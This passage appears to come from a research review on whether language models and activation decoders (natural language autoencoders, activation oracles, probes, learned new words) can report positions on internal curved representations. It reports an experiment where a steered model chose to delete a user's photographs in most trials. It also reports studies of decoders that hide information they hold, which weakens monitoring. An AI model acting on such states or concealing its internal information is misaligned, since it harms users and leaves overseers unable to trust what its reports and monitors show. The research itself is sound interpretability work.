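This vector points at 108.8°, about 6° past Wednesday and more than 45° short of Thursday. A verbalizer that translated it faithfully would probably write "Wednesday" and fail the test. To test a curved representation, researchers have to rotate the activation or move it along the curve.

### What a position is worth to the objective

An NLA's reward for describing a position depends on how much of the variance that position accounts for. Suppose that a ring holds a share s of the variance among activations, and that the reconstruction recovers a share q of the variation on the ring. The ring then contributes

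s · q

to the FVE. If the ring holds 1% of the variance, losing it entirely costs 0.01.

The reward for precision within a day is even smaller. If the ring were continuous, naming the nearest of seven days would recover 93.5% of its variation by the rounding formula given earlier, leaving 6.5% for a more precise answer to recover.

| What the reconstruction recovers | Contribution to FVE |
|---|---|
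| Nothing about the day | 0 |
| The nearest day | 0.00935 |
| The exact angle | 0.01 |

Going from the nearest day to the exact angle adds only 0.00065, about a fourteenth of what the day itself adds. Reinforcement learning has to detect this gain amid random differences between descriptions. Because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, training would need roughly 200 times as many descriptions to detect the extra precision as to detect the day.

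The objective also discourages guessing. On a ring of radius 1, the reconstructor's squared error is 1 if it places the activation at the centre. If it places the activation at the point for a wrong day, the error is 0.75 for a neighbouring day but 2.45 for a day two steps away. When the day is uncertain, the verbalizer may therefore get a lower error by leaving it out.

A weekday is less likely to be lost from a description, because its name is usually in the text and a verbalizer that quotes the last few words will include it. Quoting does not preserve a character count, because the text does not state the count and a short quotation does not show how long the line is. The mathematical methods that Bazzani and Mossing saw drop out of descriptions during long training may have been lost for the same reason.

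*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how much one detail matters by using the reconstructor of a released NLA to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent copies of itself, edited to include one false claim, in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), so the reconstructor may have performed little better than chance. The edits concerned facts about the conversation, not positions on a curve, but changing "42 characters" to "35 characters" would be the same kind of edit.

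### A round-trip test

The most direct way to find out whether a position survives would be to send it through text and back:

1. Fit a curve φ through the average activations for known values, at the layer the NLA reads.
2. Take a real activation h with value c and move it to a new value c′, leaving everything else alone: h′ = h + φ(c′) − φ(c).
3. Have the verbalizer describe h′ and another model paraphrase the description, to break up any private code.
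4. Have the reconstructor turn the paraphrase into an activation, correct any constant offset, and find the nearest point on the curve. Its value is ĉ.
5. Measure the error ĉ − c′, going the short way round if the curve is a loop.

The pattern of errors over many values of c′ would be more informative than their average. If the decoder preserves the position, ĉ rises steadily with c′. If ĉ stays at the old value c, the decoder is inferring the value from the surrounding text, which the move did not change. If ĉ is the same for every activation, the decoder has a default, like the oracle's "10". A staircase would mean that the decoder preserves only named values. On a continuous ring with seven names, rounding to the nearest name would by itself produce a typical error of about 15°.

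Researchers should also check whether the description itself contains the value, because a reconstructor could recover it from hints that a person would miss. A probe on h′ would show how much error existed before any translation.

Weekdays would be a poor choice of curve because there may be nothing between the named days, and even the named days are noisy. If the scatter that Gupta and colleagues measured in ordinary text is equal in all directions, it amounts to an error of roughly 26° in the angle, half the gap between neighbouring days, before a decoder writes anything. Most of this error is a shift caused by the preceding text, which researchers could cancel by comparing the reconstructions of h and h′. Character counts are better suited because ordinary text passes through every value. However, the NLA would have to read a layer where the count curve exists, and the NLAs released for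 open models all read much later layers than those in which researchers have found such curves.

Nobody appears to have published this test, although the first half of it is routine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports moving activations in even steps between the averages for temperatures, ages and days. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes similar paths through weekdays, months, letters and ages from 10 to 99, which its method learns without labelled values. Both studies measured what the model did next, but neither gave the moved activations to a decoder. Blasi Núñez and colleagues converted activations to text and back, but they measured overall FVE rather than a coordinate. The maths test that changed one number comes closest because it checked whether the reconstruction followed a known change, but it did not place the numbers on a curve.

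An experiment in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one way the test could mislead. A text autoencoder compresses a whole text into vectors and rebuilds the text from them. When the paper's autoencoder decoded the point halfway between the vectors for two texts, the result was often readable and locally coherent, but usually not a meaningful average of the two. An NLA might likewise write a fluent description of a point between 40 and 50 characters without conveying that the count is 45.

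## Whether access or expression is the obstacle

A model may report a position on a curve poorly for any of three reasons. The position may never reach the process that writes the report, which is a failure of access. It may reach that process but have no words to describe it, which is a failure of expressibility. Or it may be an artefact that exists only on the curve researchers drew through their averages, as may be true of the empty arcs between weekdays. The model needs a new internal connection in the first case and a vocabulary in the second. In the third, the report needs no correction, because the position it leaves out isn't in the model.

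### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help separate these explanations: a linear probe, training the model to report, a new word or number scale, and an outside decoder.

A probe can find a value in a model's activations that the model never reports. The model may lack words for the value, or its later layers may not use the information when producing the output. A successful probe is compatible with either explanation. The reading could also be an artefact, because a probe trained only on named values still gives readings for points between them, even where no real activations lie. To detect an artefact, researchers need to run the probe on ordinary inputs that should have in-between values and check whether the readings fall in between.

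If the model lacks only the words for a state, the connection from the state to the answer already exists, so a little training should be enough for it to report the state, even at values it wasn't trained on. If the connection is missing, training has to build one, and it may work only for the values in the training set. A model could pass this test even if the state is an artefact, since it can learn to label vectors that occur only when researchers insert them.

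Adding a word while leaving the rest of the model unchanged supplies vocabulary but no new connection to the representation. Researchers can give an outside decoder the activation directly, which bypasses a missing connection, but the decoder still has to write in ordinary language.

| Test | No access | No words | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on ordinary inputs | Finds the value, though perhaps not where the model writes its answer | Finds the value where the model writes its answer | Finds only the named values |
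| Training the model to report | Can work, but perhaps only for the trained values | Works quickly and extends to new values | Works only for points that researchers construct |
| New word or scale, other weights frozen | Does not help | Helps | Has no use in ordinary text |
| Outside decoder | Can succeed | Fails unless it also learns the new words | Names the nearest real value or gives inconsistent descriptions |

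### Probes and reports on the same trials

Rubin and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own answers on the same trials, in their test of which of nine sentences researchers had altered. The two scores are easier to compare as amounts of information. If the wrong answers fall evenly on the other eight sentences, an accuracy of p conveys

log₂ 9 − H(p) − (1 − p)·log₂ 8 bits, where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

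A perfect answer conveys log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and guessing conveys none.

| OLMo 3 32B | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, early in training | 98.3% | 3.0 bits |
| Model's answer, early in training | 11.1% | 0 bits |
| Probe, finished base model | 99.1% | 3.1 bits |
| Model's answer, finished base model | 89.6% | 2.4 bits |

A lack of words cannot explain the early gap, because the answer is just a digit from 1 to 9. An artefact cannot explain it either, because the researchers made the alteration themselves. That leaves access, but the comparison favours the probes, since each learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had to answer without any examples. Early in its training, the model may not have understood the question.

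A probe also works to some extent in an untrained network, even when the prompt contains no instructions or question. With a very strong alteration, a probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an alteration. A probe therefore shows what a model could report at best, and a model may report less than that even if nothing is blocking it.

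### A state that models can learn to name

Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* adds training to the comparison. Ferrara injected a direction for pain into the middle layers of a model while it worked on a neutral task, then asked which of five options best described any change: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. In the main runs, the smaller models never named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the remaining combination, one model named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of 120 trials when given only its own altered answer, without the injection.

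At the last token before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, compared with 58 to 77% from the altered text alone. The state also affected what the models did. Given a choice between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29% with a sadness direction. Yet the models did not use the ordinary name for this state.

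Ferrara then trained a small set of added weights to report the injected state, using the same text in every condition so that only the activations could reveal it. On 40 new tasks, the smaller models named the correct state every time. Without this training, they never named pain, sadness or fear on the same material.

This training could have opened an existing connection or built a new one, so Ferrara trained the weights on six directions and tested them on five others. Qwen2.5-7B named the trained states in every trial and the new ones in 0 to 6% of trials. It always called sadness "pain", the trained direction most similar to it. Llama 3.1 8B named none of the new states. The training seems more likely to have built a connection for particular states than to have supplied words for a general ability the models already had. However, the training had never rewarded the labels for the new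 states, which may have made the models less likely to use them. When the question was worded differently, Qwen correctly named anger, an untrained state, in 51% of trials.

The same test would be useful for curves. Researchers could train a model to report its character count at 30, 40 and 50, then set the count to 42. If the model answered "40", it would have learned three labels, whereas "42" would suggest it could read the position between them.

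### Attention heads that control the report

Information can also reach the later layers without producing a report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44 to 66% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the positions.

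The researchers found two groups of attention heads that affect the answer. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection and so contained the location.

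Another experiment combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at a different position. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5%. The two groups' roles partly overlap, because both affect how often the models report a position.

Suppressing a report in this way does not change the model's vocabulary. A "no" from a model is therefore weak evidence that its later layers contain no information about the change. A partly closed gate might also help explain why the confidence behind a "no" can fall without the answer changing, although Zou and colleagues did not test this.

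They also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. A gate head's response depends on the size of the change in the earlier tokens' keys and on how well it lines up with the head's query. For the easily located concepts, the main part of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. A large movement along a curve could likewise go unreported if it points in a direction to which these heads barely respond. The evidence comes from strong artificial injections, and the main experiments used the 300 concepts that each model located best. The heads may respond differently to a change that arises in ordinary processing.

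### What a decoder can recover and suppress

If a model has words for something but no access to it, a decoder that receives the activation should do better than the model. Bazzani and Mossing found this pattern for an author's era, native language and age group. They gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random places in it. Across 32 ways of asking the question, Qwen was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

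Qwen must compute similar activations whenever it reads the document, so it seems to have information about the author that it does not use when asked. Vocabulary cannot be the obstacle, because the answers are familiar categories such as a language. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, which shows that the text contains the clues and a more capable model can put them into words.

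Alternatively, the decoder may have contributed information from its own training. If Bazzani and Mossing's decoder had the same warm start as the original NLAs, the stronger model's summaries could have taught it to identify and mention an author's era. Qwen would then have benefited from the decoder's additional training as well as from the activations. Giving Qwen the same training on documents would help separate the two effects.

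Decoders can also develop access problems. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each version, expecting it to become a specialist in that version's secret. These are the results for the versions that gave helpful hints and had learned only from secret-word conversations:

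| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A version with a different secret word | 71% |
| The version being tested | 35% |

The secret was still present in the specialist oracle's activations, where a probe could identify it far better than chance, but the word fell in the oracle's ranking of possible outputs towards the last layers. Undoing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability. This result is more convincing evidence than the probe, because a probe might detect which version of Qwen an activation came from rather than the word itself.

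The secret was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so the oracle may have learned to treat it as background. The experiments do not establish this. If so, a decoder could similarly learn to ignore the shape of the weekday ring while still naming the day.

All these failures involve things that already have names: a sentence number, pain, a position in a list, an author's era, or "leaf". They show that access can fail even when words are available, but they cannot show whether words would be enough to describe a position on an unfamiliar curve if a model had full access to it. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers supply the words.

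### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models divide the world into concepts differently, so they need new words for each other's concepts. A familiar label can hide this difference. Researchers once called part of a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity followed the sentiment of film reviews, but the network's concept may differ systematically from ours. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to work out what it means.

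One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining ideas they already have. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, granting that a description may be possible for any concept, but they say it could be long and cumbersome, as talking about houses would be without the word "house". A short name is easier to reuse and to combine with other words, as in "houseboat". Their argument is more about convenience than a strict limit of language, which fits the earlier result that precision depends mainly on what writer and reader have agreed on.

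Researchers trained a new word to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. They had the model score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word to favour the best answer over the worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to the answers it produced when asked for "extremely" good ones in the new sense, and 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not" good. The word had some effect, but these scores do not tell a person what Gemma means by it.

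### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model to define a new word it had learned. They added a token for the word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that token's input vector. The prompts had the form "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. The training answers had a particular property, such as being a single sentence or being wrong, but nobody told the model what the property was.

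Gemma could often describe it anyway. It said that the word for wrong answers stood for answers without complete, coherent or meaningful content. To check such definitions, the researchers replaced the new word with the definition and measured how much of the intended effect remained:

score = (result − normal result) / (result in the training answers − normal result)

For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences. The score is 65%, because this reduction of 27.1 sentences covers 65% of the 41.7-sentence gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers.

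| Property of the answers | New word | Full description | Best synonym in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A full description therefore produced most of the effect, much more than a single existing word did. This supports the idea that a model can describe a newly learned vector in ordinary language without any change to its other weights.

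The word "lack" shows that text can convey a meaning to a model without conveying it to a person. Few readers would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for one also worked, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Their replacement test measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour, so a description could pass and still be useless to a human reader.

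#### What these experiments leave open

Most of the properties in the table already have names, such as "short" or "flattering", so the model may have translated the new vector into words it had already learned. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when no such words exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the full descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and it may have inferred some properties from the style of those answers rather than their content. The researchers suspect this happened with the frequent use of "like".

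One property had no everyday name: answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. With a new word for this property, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% with examples in the prompt. A new word can thus control a property that has no short name, but the experiment did not test whether the model could explain it.

In this work the model can also read the new word but cannot write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) removed that restriction by also training an output vector, but the model learned to use the word for behaviour in a text, not for its own activations. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), a model asked about its new words occasionally made up more words, which are uninformative to a reader who does not already know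 their meaning.

A new word probably works best for something the model already represents. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a learned token for the Eiffel Tower that let a model answer questions about the tower's architect and location. A token for an invented tower in Montevideo captured the general idea, but the model made up names, dates and heights. A word trained for a point between Tuesday and Wednesday might be similarly unreliable if nothing in the model corresponds to that point. A fluent definition of the word would not prove that the model represents the point.

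### Labels for directions without names

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, came closer to giving a model words for its own activations. They borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by seeing a measurement of it. The researchers recorded a model's average activation h for each of many sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, projected it onto a chosen direction w, and converted the result into a label, usually 0 or 1. They then gave the model a prompt containing a series of labelled sentences and had it label a new one. The labels represented only a position along w, and the model's weights stayed the same, so the examples worked like the definition of a new word. Labels with more than two levels, which form a crude number scale, gave similar results.

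Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best when w was a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, most of which had no clear meaning. The model still did fairly well on those that explained much of the variance, so the lack of an everyday name was not a complete barrier. It did worse on components that explained little of the variance, although it had the same kind of labels for them, and it remained well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve.

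These results suggest that access limits reports more than vocabulary does, at least for these directions. They also suggest that a coordinate accounting for little of the variance would be harder to report, as it is for an NLA. But a direction with little variance may also be harder to learn from a limited number of examples, even with full access.

A more serious objection is that each label depends on a sentence the model can read, so the model could learn that certain topics or phrases usually get a 1 without consulting its own activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) addresses this problem for a related task, in which a model has to control its activations instead of reporting them. In its stricter design, an outside observer cannot work out the target. With four open models and three datasets, the control effects were statistically significant only in some settings. The paper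 concludes that the earlier positive results do not rule out superficial explanations.

A similar experiment could test whether a model that cannot report its position on a curve lacks the words or lacks access. Researchers would choose a coordinate without an everyday name and move activations along it while keeping the sentence the same, so that the text could not reveal the label. They would show the model labels for part of the range and ask it to label positions in the rest. If the frozen model gave the right numbers, it would already have had access and needed only a scale. If it failed but a probe and a decoder succeeded, access would be the likelier obstacle. If ordinary text never produced those positions, even perfect results would apply only to states the researchers had created.
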